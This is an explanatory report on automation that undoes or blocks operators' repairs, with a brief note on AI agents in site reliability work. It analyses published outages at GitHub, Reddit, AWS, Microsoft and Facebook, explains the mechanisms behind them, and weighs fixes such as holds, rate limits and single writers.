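# Automation that locks its operators out, in infrastructure and in AI agents

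## What does it mean for automation to lock people out?

Most large computer services rely on software that automatically restarts crashed programs, moves work away from failing machines and adds capacity when traffic rises, usually with nobody watching. The operators, who are responsible for keeping the service running, step in when that isn't enough, but occasionally the automation blocks them.

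GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had this problem on two consecutive days in September 2012. A routine change slowed its main database so much that it failed an automatic test. The automation moved the database's work to another server, then moved it back when the second server also had trouble. An engineer switched the automation off and the site recovered. Switching it on again the next morning crashed the management software and left a server with out-of-date data acting as the main database for seven minutes, during which outsiders could open 16 private repositories. GitHub (2012) wrote that its operations team would have rejected each of those automatic moves if asked beforehand.

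### The working parts

Most automation of this kind is a control loop, which repeatedly measures something, compares it with a target, and acts on the difference. A thermostat does this with room temperature. Kubernetes is a widely used system that runs programs across many machines, and *Controllers*, a page of its documentation, uses the thermostat to explain its design. In Kubernetes, the target is a record of how the system should look, called the desired state. A reconciliation loop is a program that keeps comparing the running system with that record and changes whatever differs. If the record calls for five copies of a web server and one dies, the loop starts another. It also starts another if an operator shuts one down on purpose without editing the record.

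Self-healing automation, also called automated remediation, is software that detects a fault and repairs it without waiting for a person. In 2011 Facebook described how its version dealt with a dead hard drive. When monitoring software raised an alert, a background program queued a repair job. The job confirmed that the drive had failed, took the server out of service and flagged it for a new drive. A technician only had to swap the drive and mark the server as repaired. The software then checked the server and put it back into service.

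Systems like this detect trouble through health checks, which are small repeated tests, such as a request that a working server should answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a sample web service that sends requests only to servers that pass. It also uses autoscaling, which automatically adds and removes servers, to keep their number within a set range. Failover moves work from a component that looks unhealthy to another one, as GitHub's automation did with the database. GitHub's first outage fits two of the common mistakes in designing failover listed in AWS's *REL11-BP02 Fail over to healthy resources*: detection that is too sensitive and the lack of a waiting period before moving back.

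Rollback returns a system to an earlier version or configuration. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a new release that took down a critical service. The engineer responsible rolled it back at once, and the outage lasted four minutes.

Engineers divide a service into a data plane, which does the work for users, and a control plane, through which people and programs manage it. For example, the control plane launches a new virtual server, which becomes part of the data plane once it is running. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that control planes have more moving parts and so are statistically more likely to fail. This is a problem for operators because most repairs are changes made through the control plane.

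### Why anyone accepts the risk

At a certain size, people cannot do this work by hand. According to the automation chapter in Google's book about running its services, the team behind the advertising database began moving it in 2008 onto the company's shared pool of machines, where tasks changed machines as often as once or twice a week. Each time a main database moved, it needed a failover, which took 30 to 90 minutes by hand. The reliability target allowed less than 30 seconds. No manual procedure could be that fast, so the team wrote a program that finished within 30 seconds 95% of the time, and the time it spent on routine operations fell by 95%.

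The other figures are similar in scale. In 2011, Facebook estimated that its repair system, which two engineers maintained, did the work of about 200 full-time administrators, and Facebook (2020) was still describing the same tool. Google's chapter describes thousands of machines that enter service, fail or go for repair every day with no effort from its operations engineers.

Automation spreads mistakes as quickly as correct changes. Google's engineers once set up a very large storage cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, a different program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data, and wiped every machine in the cluster. The data survived because there were copies elsewhere.

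GitHub's remedy in 2012 was to let only members of its operations team start a failover of the main database. That was sensible for a single database that rarely needed one. Google's advertising team did not have that option because it expected several failovers a week.

### Four forms of lockout

In this report, lockout means that automation, or a failure that automation caused or spread, prevents operators from making a repair or keeping it in place. It takes four forms, and a single outage can involve several of them.

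Automation can reverse an operator's change. BYU's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* describes how, in August 2016, Reddit engineers switched off the autoscaler before an upgrade, but another program detected the manual edit and switched the autoscaler back on.

Automation can also keep an outage going after engineers fix the original cause. A long outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 began when a database service called DynamoDB lost its entry in DNS, the internet's address book. Engineers restored the entry at 2:25 a.m., according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), but customers still could not launch new virtual servers. The software that manages the physical machines had lost its regular check-ins with them and was trying to renew them all at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue.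 Engineers had no established procedure for this, and they broke the cycle by holding back new work and restarting the management machines. Researchers call such a self-sustaining outage a metastable failure.

Sometimes operators know what to do but cannot reach the system to do it. The usual reason is a circular dependency, where the tool needed for the repair depends on the thing that has broken. The missing DNS entry in October 2025 disabled some of AWS's internal tools, and engineers had to restore those before the rest of the recovery could proceed. Many customers also could not sign in to the console they use to manage their own systems. AWS's *Static stability* describes preventing circular dependencies as a design aim because they can stop a service from recovering.

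Automation can also lock people out by making a change they can't safely reverse. In October 2018, GitHub's East Coast data centre lost its connection for 43 seconds, and the failover software sent all new database writes to the West Coast. InfoQ's *GitHub incident analysis* (2018) reports that by the time engineers understood what had happened, the West Coast copy had nearly 40 minutes of new data, while the East Coast copy held a few seconds of data that had never reached the West Coast. Simply switching back would have lost data.

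### Caused by automation, or only not prevented

Automation can be involved in an outage without being to blame for it. A fairer test is whether the operators would still have been stuck if the automation had been switched off.

For the October 2025 outage, the answer depends on the hour. Automation alone emptied DynamoDB's main DNS entry. Services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records. One program wrote plans for these records, and three independent copies of a second program applied them. One copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but that check was out of date by the time the copy reached DynamoDB's main entry, so it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another copy, which was cleaning up old plans, then deleted the plan now in use. This removed every address from the entry and left the records in a state that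 no copy could update, so people had to fix them by hand.

Later that morning, health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The results alternated between pass and fail, which caused automatic failover to remove healthy capacity from service. The connection errors stopped when engineers disabled the failover at 9:36, which is strong evidence that the failover was causing them.

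The loss of internal tools and sign-ins, by contrast, came from how AWS had connected its systems. Automation triggered it, but those tools and sign-ins depended on DynamoDB and would also have failed if a person had deleted the same DNS entry by mistake. Courtney Nash, who runs a public collection of incident reports called the VOID, makes a similar distinction in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), which codes automation as a contributing factor separately from automation as a hindrance to the repair.

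After the outage, AWS switched off the two DNS programs worldwide until it could fix them, which shows that even automation on that scale can be stopped for a while.

### The operator's position

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job therefore shrinks to the hardest cases and no longer provides the practice needed to handle them.

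She described how automation leaves operators less able to take over. Their skill fades without use. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a rusty one overshoots, corrects, and cannot tell whether the plant is misbehaving or their own control is at fault. Their knowledge fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. They also lose their sense of what the plant is currently doing. Operators working by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get that sense, but someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have the time. Watching the automation doesn't make up for this, because even a motivated person cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. A good controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Her last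 irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on training.

The paper is a short essay that draws on other people's studies. Its points about smooth manual control matter little to an engineer typing commands, but its points about knowledge and the current state of the system carry over much better. John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, made that case to his own field in Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation*, which links to GitHub's 2012 account. He also reproduced a ten-step scale of automation by the researchers Sheridan and Verplank. It runs from a computer that offers no help, through ones that need human approval or give the human a limited time to veto, to one that decides everything and ignores the human. GitHub's remedy moved one decision down that scale and left the rest of its automation unchanged.

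Google's chapter on automation cites Bainbridge and adds a point she did not make. Designers assume that operators will still be able to act manually when the automation fails. Over time this stops being true because nobody has maintained the functions that manual action depends on, so even a skilled operator may have no way to step in.

In *AI in SRE*, a more recent paper, Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues take nearly the opposite position on training. They call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that do not scale once AI takes over routine repairs, and they want engineers to design the limits within which AI agents act. Whether that answers Bainbridge depends on what work is left for people. At the second-highest of the paper's five levels of autonomy, the software handles well-defined incidents by itself and humans still deal with novel ones, which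 is the arrangement she warned about. Her objection stops applying only at the highest level, where the software manages every incident to the end.

### Postmortems as evidence

Most of what outsiders know about lockouts comes from postmortems, which are organisations' written accounts of an incident, its causes and the planned fixes. Google's triggers for writing one include visible downtime, any data loss and intervention by an on-call engineer. Its engineers write postmortems "blamelessly", assuming that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, because people who expect punishment keep quiet.

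Nearly all of these documents stay inside the company. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on a sample of thousands from 2010 to 2017, but the public sees only the totals, which show that new software releases triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes 31%. AWS promises a public summary only when an incident has broad and significant effects on customers and meets another condition, such as the failure of a large share of control-plane requests. By July 2026 AWS listed 18 summaries, going back to April 2011. Data Center Knowledge's *AWS outage aftermath* found none 30 days after an outage that had hurt many customers, and a spokesperson replied that the company does not publish one for every event. Outside attention may also influence what AWS discloses. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Handling a Regional Outage*, AWS stayed silent about another outage until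 the article was about to appear.

The published cases tend to be large and embarrassing, since a lockout that only gives one team a bad night leaves no public record. Each account is written by the organization at fault, which has customers to win back, so its admissions deserve more trust than its reassurances. GitHub, for example, gained nothing by naming its own failover automation as the root cause of two outages.

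Public incident reports often leave out the period when a lockout happens, between the alarm and the repair. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) describes a brief search through 584 incident reports for 15 detailed enough to study. Most of the public ones gave the cause and the remedy, often to assure users that the trouble was over, but omitted how engineers had detected and investigated the problem. If an engineer spent forty minutes unable to log in, the published report may mention only a forty-minute delay, or nothing at all. Readers who fill in the missing details can get them wrong. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models diagnose cloud incidents, labelled causes and fixes from public reports without input from the people who ran the systems, and it acknowledges that some labels may reflect the researchers' own interpretation. Anyone who sorts published outages into forms of lockout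 runs the same risk.

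## How does automation come to undo its operators' repairs?

The simplest published case is Reddit's outage of 11 August 2016. Reddit was moving its servers from an older part of Amazon's cloud to a newer one. The last piece to move was ZooKeeper, a program that keeps small shared records for other programs. A background program on each server registered the server in ZooKeeper, and Reddit's autoscaler treated any server missing from the register as dead.

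In his talk *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, Neil Williams, then head of the infrastructure team, described the plan for moving to a new ZooKeeper cluster. Engineers would start the new cluster, stop the autoscaler, point every server's background program at the new cluster, then point the autoscaler there too and restart it. They had moved about a third of the servers when Puppet, which keeps machines set up according to a central record, made its half-hourly run. Under that record, the autoscaler was supposed to be running, so Puppet started it. The autoscaler was still reading the old cluster, where the moved servers no longer appeared, so it terminated them.

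*Reddit's Architecture* (Williams, 2017), the slides for the talk, puts the loss at hundreds of servers. According to Reddit's announcement, quoted by BYU, the autoscaler removed them in 16 seconds. Launching new servers was easy enough, but the autoscaler also managed the servers that held Reddit's caches, the copies of popular data that take most of the load off the databases. The replacement cache servers started empty, and the databases could not handle the extra requests. The site was down for an hour and a half and slow for about another hour and a half.

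Some accounts of the outage contain mistakes. Reddit had switched off the autoscaler, but The Register (2016) reported that it had switched off ZooKeeper and that the package manager had switched ZooKeeper back on. ZooKeeper only holds records and cannot terminate anything. BYU's page dates the outage to 2017, a year after The Register's story appeared.

Puppet worked as designed, since Reddit's engineers had stopped the autoscaler without changing the record that made Puppet keep it running. Red Hat's *Restoring manual changes overwritten by a Puppet run* warns administrators of one of its products that rerunning the installer will overwrite their manual changes unless they have used options that make Puppet leave certain files alone.

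### How long a manual change lasts

If a reconciliation loop runs every T minutes and an operator changes something by hand at a random moment, the change survives until the next run, which is at most T minutes away and T/2 on average. With Reddit's half-hourly runs, the change would last at most 30 minutes and 15 on average.

If the automation reverts manual changes every T minutes, a job that needs a change to stay in place for d minutes succeeds with probability 1 − d/T when d is less than T, and never when d is greater. On Reddit's schedule, a ten-minute job would succeed two times out of three. An engineer would then have almost an even chance of doing the job twice without trouble, and could wrongly conclude that the method is safe.

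The operator has less time when there are more machines. If n machines run the loop at unrelated times and the change has to hold on all of them, the first reversal comes after T/(n + 1) minutes on average, which is under three minutes for ten machines on a half-hourly schedule. All this assumes that the loop runs on a timer. If it responds to each change as it happens, the operator has no time.

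### The race at AWS

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began when copies of one program overwrote each other's work. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* outlines what happened, and Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the mechanism more fully in a conference talk. Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

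In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which spread incoming requests across servers. A program called the Planner monitors their health and capacity and writes DNS plans, which are text files that list the load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, called Enactors, apply the plans through Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Each copy runs in a separate group of data centres and can do the whole job alone, so updates continue if one group fails.

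An Enactor builds a complete new set of records beside the live one, then switches a pointer so that DynamoDB's public address leads to the new set. Switching the pointer back restores the earlier plan. The Enactors therefore keep recent sets and delete only very old ones, which would otherwise fill up Route 53.

The Enactors use a lock to take turns. The lock is a DNS record containing the name of the Enactor that holds it and an expiry time. Other AWS teams use DynamoDB for such locks, but DynamoDB's own team needed one that would work while DynamoDB was down. An Enactor that fails to get the lock waits and tries again.

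The lock kept two Enactors from changing the same address at the same moment. It did nothing about the age of the plan that an Enactor installed. Checking the age only once, at the start, was normally harmless, since the work took little time and a newer plan would soon replace one that was slightly out of date. The Enactor that fell behind that night had failed to get the lock several times in a row. With two Enactors and invented plan numbers, the race went like this:

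| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Live plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the live plan | Picks up plan 110 too | 109 |
| 2 | Keeps failing to get the lock | Applies newer plans, up to 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Gets the lock and installs plan 110 without checking again | Starts deleting plans much older than 145 | 110 |
| 4 | Goes on to its next task | Deletes plan 110 | None |
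| 5 | Cannot install plan 146 | Cannot install plan 146 | None |

The outage would have been large but short if plan 146 could have been installed, but a feature meant to help operators blocked it. Whenever an Enactor switched the main pointer, it also set a second pointer to the plan that had just been live, so that an operator could quickly return to it. Both changes were made in a single transaction, so if one failed, neither took effect. The live plan was gone, which left the second pointer with nothing to point to. The code could not handle that case, so every later update failed until people stepped in.

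Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about software failures, lists five mechanisms that combined to cause the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing transaction and the pointer for going back. AWS had added all five to make the system more reliable. After the outage, its engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description that a computer searches for forbidden states. They found that later, smaller changes had introduced the race, so a model of the original design would not have revealed it.

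Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records. Hundreds of alarms had gone off, and the engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. The plans were labeled with long random identifiers, not numbers like those in the table, and tired people found the identifiers hard to compare. Many of the team's repair tools also depended on a working Enactor.

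### The rest of the day

New virtual servers still would not start after the DNS repair because AWS's management software had lost its leases, or time-limited claims, on the physical machines. The software renews each lease every few minutes through a check that needs DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the two and a half hours without DynamoDB. Existing virtual servers kept running, but a machine without a lease could not accept new ones.

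AWS's engineers first tried several other remedies for the pile-up of lease renewals. At 4:14 a.m. Pacific time they began limiting new work and restarting selected management machines, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease again. Nothing reversed an engineer's change during this part of the outage.

The backlog then delayed the network settings of new servers, which made the results of the load balancers' health checks keep changing. Each change took capacity out of service or put it back, and the extra work slowed the health-checking system. Those delays set off the automatic failover. Engineers disabled the failover at 9:36 a.m., almost three hours after monitoring had detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., once new servers were working normally.

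Other automatic repairs made things worse because they needed new servers too. At Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, failed health checks caused servers to be terminated while AWS was still struggling to launch replacements. At Redshift, a data-analysis service, some machines' credentials had expired, so its automation began replacing those machines. It could not finish without new servers, so the affected databases stayed in a "modifying" state and could not answer queries. Operators restored the last of these databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the time AWS gives for the end of the outage.

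AWS finished switching off the DNS automation in all its regions at 5:38 a.m. on 20 October. Its engineers knew by then that there was a race condition, though not exactly how it worked, and the same failure could have happened in any other region. AWS could run without the automation because it adds capacity to DynamoDB weeks or months ahead of need, and DNS kept returning the addresses in the last plan. Howard, in Kazuya's transcript, recommends designing systems that can freeze in place like this. AWS had a tested fix on 22 October, and the automation was running again everywhere by the 28th.

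### A key marked to be kept

Microsoft's sign-in outage of 15 March 2021 is different because operators had given the automation an explicit instruction. When someone signs in through Microsoft, the company issues a token signed with a secret key, and applications check the signature against a public list of keys. An automated system regularly removes keys no longer in use. According to a preliminary analysis posted on Microsoft's help forum (Turscak, 2021, *Notification*), engineers had marked one key "retain" for longer than usual because of a complicated migration, but a bug made the automation ignore the mark and remove the key.

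The list changed at about 19:00 UTC. As applications picked up the new version, they stopped accepting tokens signed with the missing key, and people could no longer get into services such as Teams and Office. Engineers restored the list at 21:05, but many applications had saved copies of the bad version, and the last affected storage systems did not recover until 09:25 the next morning. Microsoft had started adding safeguards to its rollout of such changes after an outage in September 2020. The safeguards for adding a key were already in place, but those for removing one were still in progress and due by mid-2021.

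A similar failure at Microsoft in February 2026 came from faulty data. A recurring security job was supposed to turn off anonymous access to storage accounts. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, a data synchronisation problem caused the job to include some accounts that needed anonymous access. Many of these held small programs that new virtual servers download during setup, so customers across many regions could not create or expand their systems. Engineers took an hour and a half to identify the job and switch it off.

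### Too many writers

At Reddit, engineers, Puppet and the autoscaler could all change which servers were running, but the engineers had no way to record "leave the autoscaler off until we finish" in a place both programs would check. Together, these two conditions explain the outage.

This explanation covers only part of what happened at AWS. Three Enactors were writing to the same DNS entry, but they overrode each other's changes, not an engineer's. A way to record a hold would not have prevented the race, because nobody knew there was anything to hold. In the Microsoft sign-in outage, a hold did exist and might have prevented the outage, but faulty code caused the automation to ignore it. The load balancers' failover acted on misleading test results, without a competing program involved.

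Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* uses STPA, a safety engineering method, to look for such conflicts. The method involves listing every command a controller can give and working out when each would be dangerous. For the Enactors, the dangerous commands include deleting a live plan and activating one that no longer exists. The analysis also found that the Enactors sent no information back to the Planner, so it could not detect that one of them was in trouble. According to the analysis, this work would have taken about two hours and could have exposed the problem beforehand. That is hard to judge, since the analysis came after the outage and relied on AWS's description of it. Still, it takes almost no effort to follow its rule of including at least two copies of any program that runs in several, because the copies may give conflicting commands.

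### Checking at the moment of writing

The obvious fix for the race at AWS is to compare the plans again at the moment of installation. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) tested the idea on a small formal model. When an Enactor's whole job was modeled as one uninterrupted action, no sequence of events could delete the live plan. When the job was split into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the computer found a sequence that deleted the live plan. The drawback of doing everything in one action is that one slow update would hold up the rest.

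A narrower check, one that rejects any plan older than the live one, would probably be enough. The Enactors already began each group of changes with a test that they still held the lock, and Route 53 rejected the whole group if the test failed. A similar test of the plan's age would have stopped plan 110 from replacing plan 145 in the table.

It would also stop an operator from going back from plan 145 to plan 140 if 145 was faulty. To allow that, the system would need to exempt people from the rule or give the old plan a new number. A rule against deleting the live plan does not have this drawback, as long as the Enactor checks which plan is live at the moment it deletes. AWS promised to fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans, but it did not describe either in detail.

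Fresh checks would not have helped Reddit. Its autoscaler read the current contents of the old ZooKeeper cluster, but that cluster was no longer the right source. The load balancers' health checks were also recent, but they wrongly marked servers as unhealthy when those servers were only waiting for their network settings.

### A single writer

Running only one Enactor would have prevented one copy from overtaking another, but if it had stopped, so would all DNS updates, including those that move traffic away from failing equipment. AWS ran three copies to avoid that. A lock is a compromise that keeps several copies running but lets only one write at a time. The lock worked as intended in October 2025, but one Enactor installed an old plan during its turn.

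For Reddit, it was more practical to let only Puppet control whether the autoscaler ran. Engineers could have set the autoscaler to off in Puppet's record, and Puppet would then have kept it off. This is slower than typing a command on the server, and it works only while Puppet and its record are available, which an operator can't count on during an outage.

The arrangement meant to ensure that there is only one writer can also fail. In 2012, GitHub's database cluster required a majority of its three servers to agree before choosing a new main database. After the management software crashed, the cluster split into a pair of servers and a lone server, and the two sides stopped accepting most of each other's messages. Both sides tried to choose a main database anyway, and the lone server, whose data was out of date, chose itself.

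### Holds, and how they end

Williams suggested that Reddit could have kept the autoscaler disabled with very little effort by adding a command at the top of its script to make it exit immediately. Puppet could then have restarted the autoscaler without doing any harm. This works only if Puppet does not also manage the script, because otherwise Puppet's next run would remove the added line.

A hold also works only if people use it. The Tor Project, which runs a network for anonymous browsing, had instructions to disable Puppet on every machine before making a certain kind of change, then test the change on a few. Its *Puppet ENC deployment failure post-mortem* describes an engineer who skipped these steps. Puppet's automatic runs spread the damage to every machine before anyone noticed the mistake.

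A hold can stop automation partway through a useful task. When a GitHub engineer suspended automatic failover in 2012, the cluster was still reconfiguring, and the suspension kept one of the standby servers from starting to copy data from the new main database. The server's data grew more out of date until a developer noticed wrong results the next morning. The engineer lifted the hold so the automation could fix this, and the management software crashed.

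An expiry time protects against forgotten holds, but operators have to choose it before they know how long the work will take. If Reddit's engineers had set a one-hour hold and needed 70 minutes, the autoscaler would have resumed while some servers were still missing from its register.

Another entry in Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes how an expiring pause on updates contributed to a large outage in September 2026. Microsoft had temporarily paused operating-system updates for a group of network gateways, the machines that connect customers' own networks to its cloud. When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short time. The restarting gateways all requested their settings from a control plane that an earlier change had slowed, and it could not keep up. Customers in more than 30 regions had trouble managing their networks over almost six hours, and some lost their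 connections.

Engineers paused the updates again after 75 minutes, but the outage ended only when they reversed the earlier change, so the expiry was one cause among several. Microsoft kept temporary pauses but decided that paused updates should resume in stages. Automation also restored some connections that night, when gateways that had failed to get their settings for about half an hour went back to the last working copy they had saved.

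### Limits on speed and quantity

Reddit's next autoscaler would not act on too many servers at once. This requires the least foresight of all the fixes, because engineers don't have to predict whether Puppet, a half-finished migration or a bug will make the program try to terminate a third of the servers. There is hardly any good reason to terminate that many. However, when a third of the servers really have died, a person has to confirm it before the autoscaler will replace them.

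Amazon has adopted similar limits after its own outages. Educative, a site that teaches programming, quotes an earlier Amazon postmortem about a tool that had removed too much capacity too quickly. Amazon slowed the tool and stopped it from reducing any part of the system below a set minimum. The minimum is necessary because a speed limit only delays the loss of capacity. A program that may remove 5% of the remaining servers every minute will still remove half of them in 14 minutes if nothing replaces them. After October 2025, AWS promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover. Many load balancers acting on the same bad information could still remove a lot of capacity together.

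Automation can also be limited in how often it repeats an action. After GitHub's outage, Matsunobu (2012), who developed a database failover tool, gave the rule "Do not repeat failover" in *Automating master failover is possible but needs care*. A database that has just taken over is slow because its cache is empty. If heavy traffic made the previous one fail its health check, the new one will probably fail too, and the automation will move the work again. Under this rule, GitHub's automation would have moved the work only once.

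Another of Reddit's fixes limited the length of its queues. Early in 2016 a discussion of a major news event was slowing down comments across the site, so engineers moved it to a separate queue. New replies went ahead of older comments still waiting in the main queue, which left the discussion incomplete. Software meant to fix such gaps requested a repair every time someone opened the page. The requests filled the queueing system's memory and froze voting and posting across the site. Engineers had to restart the system, which lost the waiting messages. Williams said that with a limit on queue length, the problem would have affected only that discussion.

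Howard raised the possibility of slowing the DNS changes themselves. Most of DynamoDB's new plans dealt with added capacity or routine shifts in traffic, which could have waited for hours, and he said that with fewer plans the race would never have shown up. Urgent changes would then need a separate fast route, but he acknowledged in Kazuya's transcript that a route used only in emergencies may not work when one comes.

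All these limits depend on counting the right thing. The Enactor at AWS deleted one plan, and Microsoft's automation removed one key, so a limit on the number of deletions would have allowed both. AWS would have needed a rule that DynamoDB's address must always lead to some minimum number of load balancers. Microsoft would have needed to check whether applications were still receiving tokens signed with the key. Microsoft introduced its February 2026 security job one region at a time, but this limited only how fast the job was installed. Once the job was running everywhere, the bad data affected every region within a short time.

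## Why can an outage continue after its cause is fixed?

An outage can also continue even when the fix stays in place. Facebook's outage on 23 September 2010 lasted about two and a half hours and continued after engineers had corrected the mistake that started it.

Facebook's programs read their settings from a cache, while a cluster of databases held the permanent copies. An automated system checked the cache for invalid settings and replaced them from the databases. As Facebook explained that day, this worked when the cache was wrong but not when the permanent copy was. Facebook had just changed one permanent copy to a value that the system treated as invalid. Every program that used the setting tried to fix it by querying the databases, and hundreds of thousands of queries a second overwhelmed them.

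The databases began returning errors. A program that received an error treated it as another invalid value and deleted its cached copy of the setting, so it had to query the databases again. By the time engineers repaired the permanent copy, the databases were too busy to answer every query, and each failure led to more queries. The engineers could stop this cycle only by cutting off all traffic to the databases, which meant turning off the site. They then let users back slowly and left the automated system off.

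### A small model of the loop

A model with invented numbers illustrates why repairing the setting was not enough. Suppose the databases can answer C = 100 queries per round, users normally create D = 60, and each failed query causes r = 2 new ones in the next round. Then:

next load = D + r × max(0, load − C)

Nothing fails while the load is 100 or less. Now suppose a brief fault pushes the load up for one round and then disappears:

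| Round | Spike to 130 | Spike to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 150 |
| 2 | 120 | 160 |
| 3 | 100 | 180 |
| 4 | 60 | 220 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 |

The smaller spike dies out and the larger one grows, although the fault is gone in both cases. The threshold is the load that stays the same from one round to the next, so L = 60 + 2(L − 100), which gives L = 140. At that load, 40 queries fail and cause 80 more, and the usual 60 bring the total to 140 again. While the load is above the capacity of 100, its distance from 140 doubles every round.

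Theduration of the fault matters as well as its size. If users create 130 queries for two rounds in a row, the load in the second round is 130 + 2 × 30 = 190, which is above the threshold.

Engineers may turn users away too late. With D = 0, the threshold rises to 200, so turning users away would still work at a load of 180. At 220, 120 queries fail and cause 240 more, so the load keeps growing even without users. Engineers then have to block the repeated queries too, as Facebook did.

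### Amazon's search for disk space

Amazon's storage outage of April 2011 involved a similar loop, but the scarce resource was disk space. AWS keeps copies of each virtual disk on several machines. When a machine loses contact with another that holds a copy, it treats the other as failed and searches for space to make a new copy. It normally finds space within milliseconds.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), the outage began during a network upgrade at 12:47 a.m. on 21 April. A mistake sent traffic onto a backup network that was too small for it, and many storage machines lost contact with each other. Engineers reversed the mistake, but once the network was back, all those machines searched at once for space to make new copies of their data. They quickly used up the free space, and many kept searching without finding any. To avoid losing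 data, machines also kept their old copies until new ones existed, which continued to take up space. About 13% of the virtual disks in the affected group of data centres stopped responding.

The searches also triggered a rare bug that crashed storage machines, and each crash left more disks in need of new copies. Requests piled up in the control plane shared by the whole region, so customers elsewhere in the region had trouble too. At 11:30 a.m. engineers found a way to stop the pointless searches without blocking other traffic between the machines, and the damage stopped spreading.

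That fix slowed the rest of the recovery. The machines needed more space, so staff physically moved servers from other parts of the region. But the fix had restricted the messages that machines used to find space, and engineers had to loosen the restrictions carefully so the old machines could use the new servers without sending a second flood of requests. They did not start adding large amounts of space until about 2 a.m. the next day. AWS never fully recovered 0.07% of the disks in the affected data centres.

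### Azure on leap day

On 29 February 2012, automatic repair spread a software bug across Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) traces the bug to a small program inside each virtual machine. When a virtual machine first started, the program created a security certificate valid for one year. It calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year, which on leap day gave the nonexistent date 29 February 2013, and the program then quit.

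When the program sent no signal for 25 minutes, software on the physical server restarted the virtual machine. After three such failures, it classified the server's hardware as faulty. Azure's "service healing" then moved all the virtual machines on that server to healthy ones, where they needed new certificates and hit the same bug. After another 75 minutes, those servers were classified as faulty too.

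As a safeguard against this, Azure limited how many servers could be marked faulty in each cluster of about 1,000. Reaching the limit stopped both healing and software updates across the cluster. Some clusters reached it 75 minutes after the bug appeared. This set off alarms, and engineers found the bug within another hour and a half. Microsoft then, for the first time, stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing applications while it prepared a fix.

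The engineers caused a second outage when, to save time, they installed a package on all the servers in seven clusters at once instead of in the usual stages. These clusters were partway through an update. The package contained a networking component that did not match the rest of it, and every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection, including those that had been working. The engineers had tried the package on one server but had not checked whether its virtual machines could reach the network.

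Healing made this outage larger, but unlike Facebook's, it did not continue after engineers had fixed the cause, a date bug that remained until the new software arrived.

### When doing nothing is safer

*Failure Recovery* (Guo, McDirmid and colleagues, 2013) uses these three outages and several others to argue that recovery software should first do no harm. It sorts harmful recovery into three classes.

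One reason an outage can continue is competition for resources, as in Amazon's search for disk space. The paper also describes a Microsoft data centre where, in March 2011, servers started processing a large backlog of stale jobs all at once. Monitoring software wrongly classified the overloaded servers as dead. Other servers then began copying the data presumed lost, became overloaded and appeared dead too.

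Another is misguided admission control. Admission control means refusing new work when a server is overloaded, which can push the overload onto other servers. In December 2010 a bug crashed a fifth of the programs running Skype, an internet calling service. This disabled 25–30% of the "supernodes", the users' programs that also provided a directory for everyone else. As the crashed programs restarted, they all contacted the remaining supernodes, which shut down to protect the computers they ran on. The paper recommends that an overloaded server keep working at a steady rate and refuse only the excess.

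In the last class, the automation misdiagnoses the failure. Azure's software treated a date bug as a hardware fault, and Facebook's programs treated a database overload as a bad setting.

Guo and colleagues argue that doing nothing may be better than risking a catastrophic failure. Without automatic recovery, Facebook would have had a wrong setting and Azure some dead virtual machines, but both services would have kept running. The researchers still want automatic recovery in general, but they want it to work more slowly and to stop when it detects that its own actions are making the failure worse.

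They admit that recovery software rarely knows enough to apply this rule, because the harm depends on the state of the whole system. They also tried to find dangerous loops in advance, in one case by drawing a diagram in which each arrow shows whether one quantity raises or lowers another. A loop with an even number of "lowers" arrows reinforces itself. In Skype's case, fewer supernodes meant more disconnected users, whose attempts to reconnect increased the load on each supernode and left fewer of them running. But designers usually describe how a single machine behaves, and quantities like the total number of live supernodes do not appear in their documents or code. Software that monitors the whole system could measure these quantities, but it would have to be quick and accurate during an overload, when it is likely to fail.

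Azure's limit shows that a crude version of the rule needs much less knowledge. The software had the wrong explanation for the failures, but it only had to count them to stop at the limit. Guo and colleagues overlook the limit when they describe the failures as spreading "ad infinitum".

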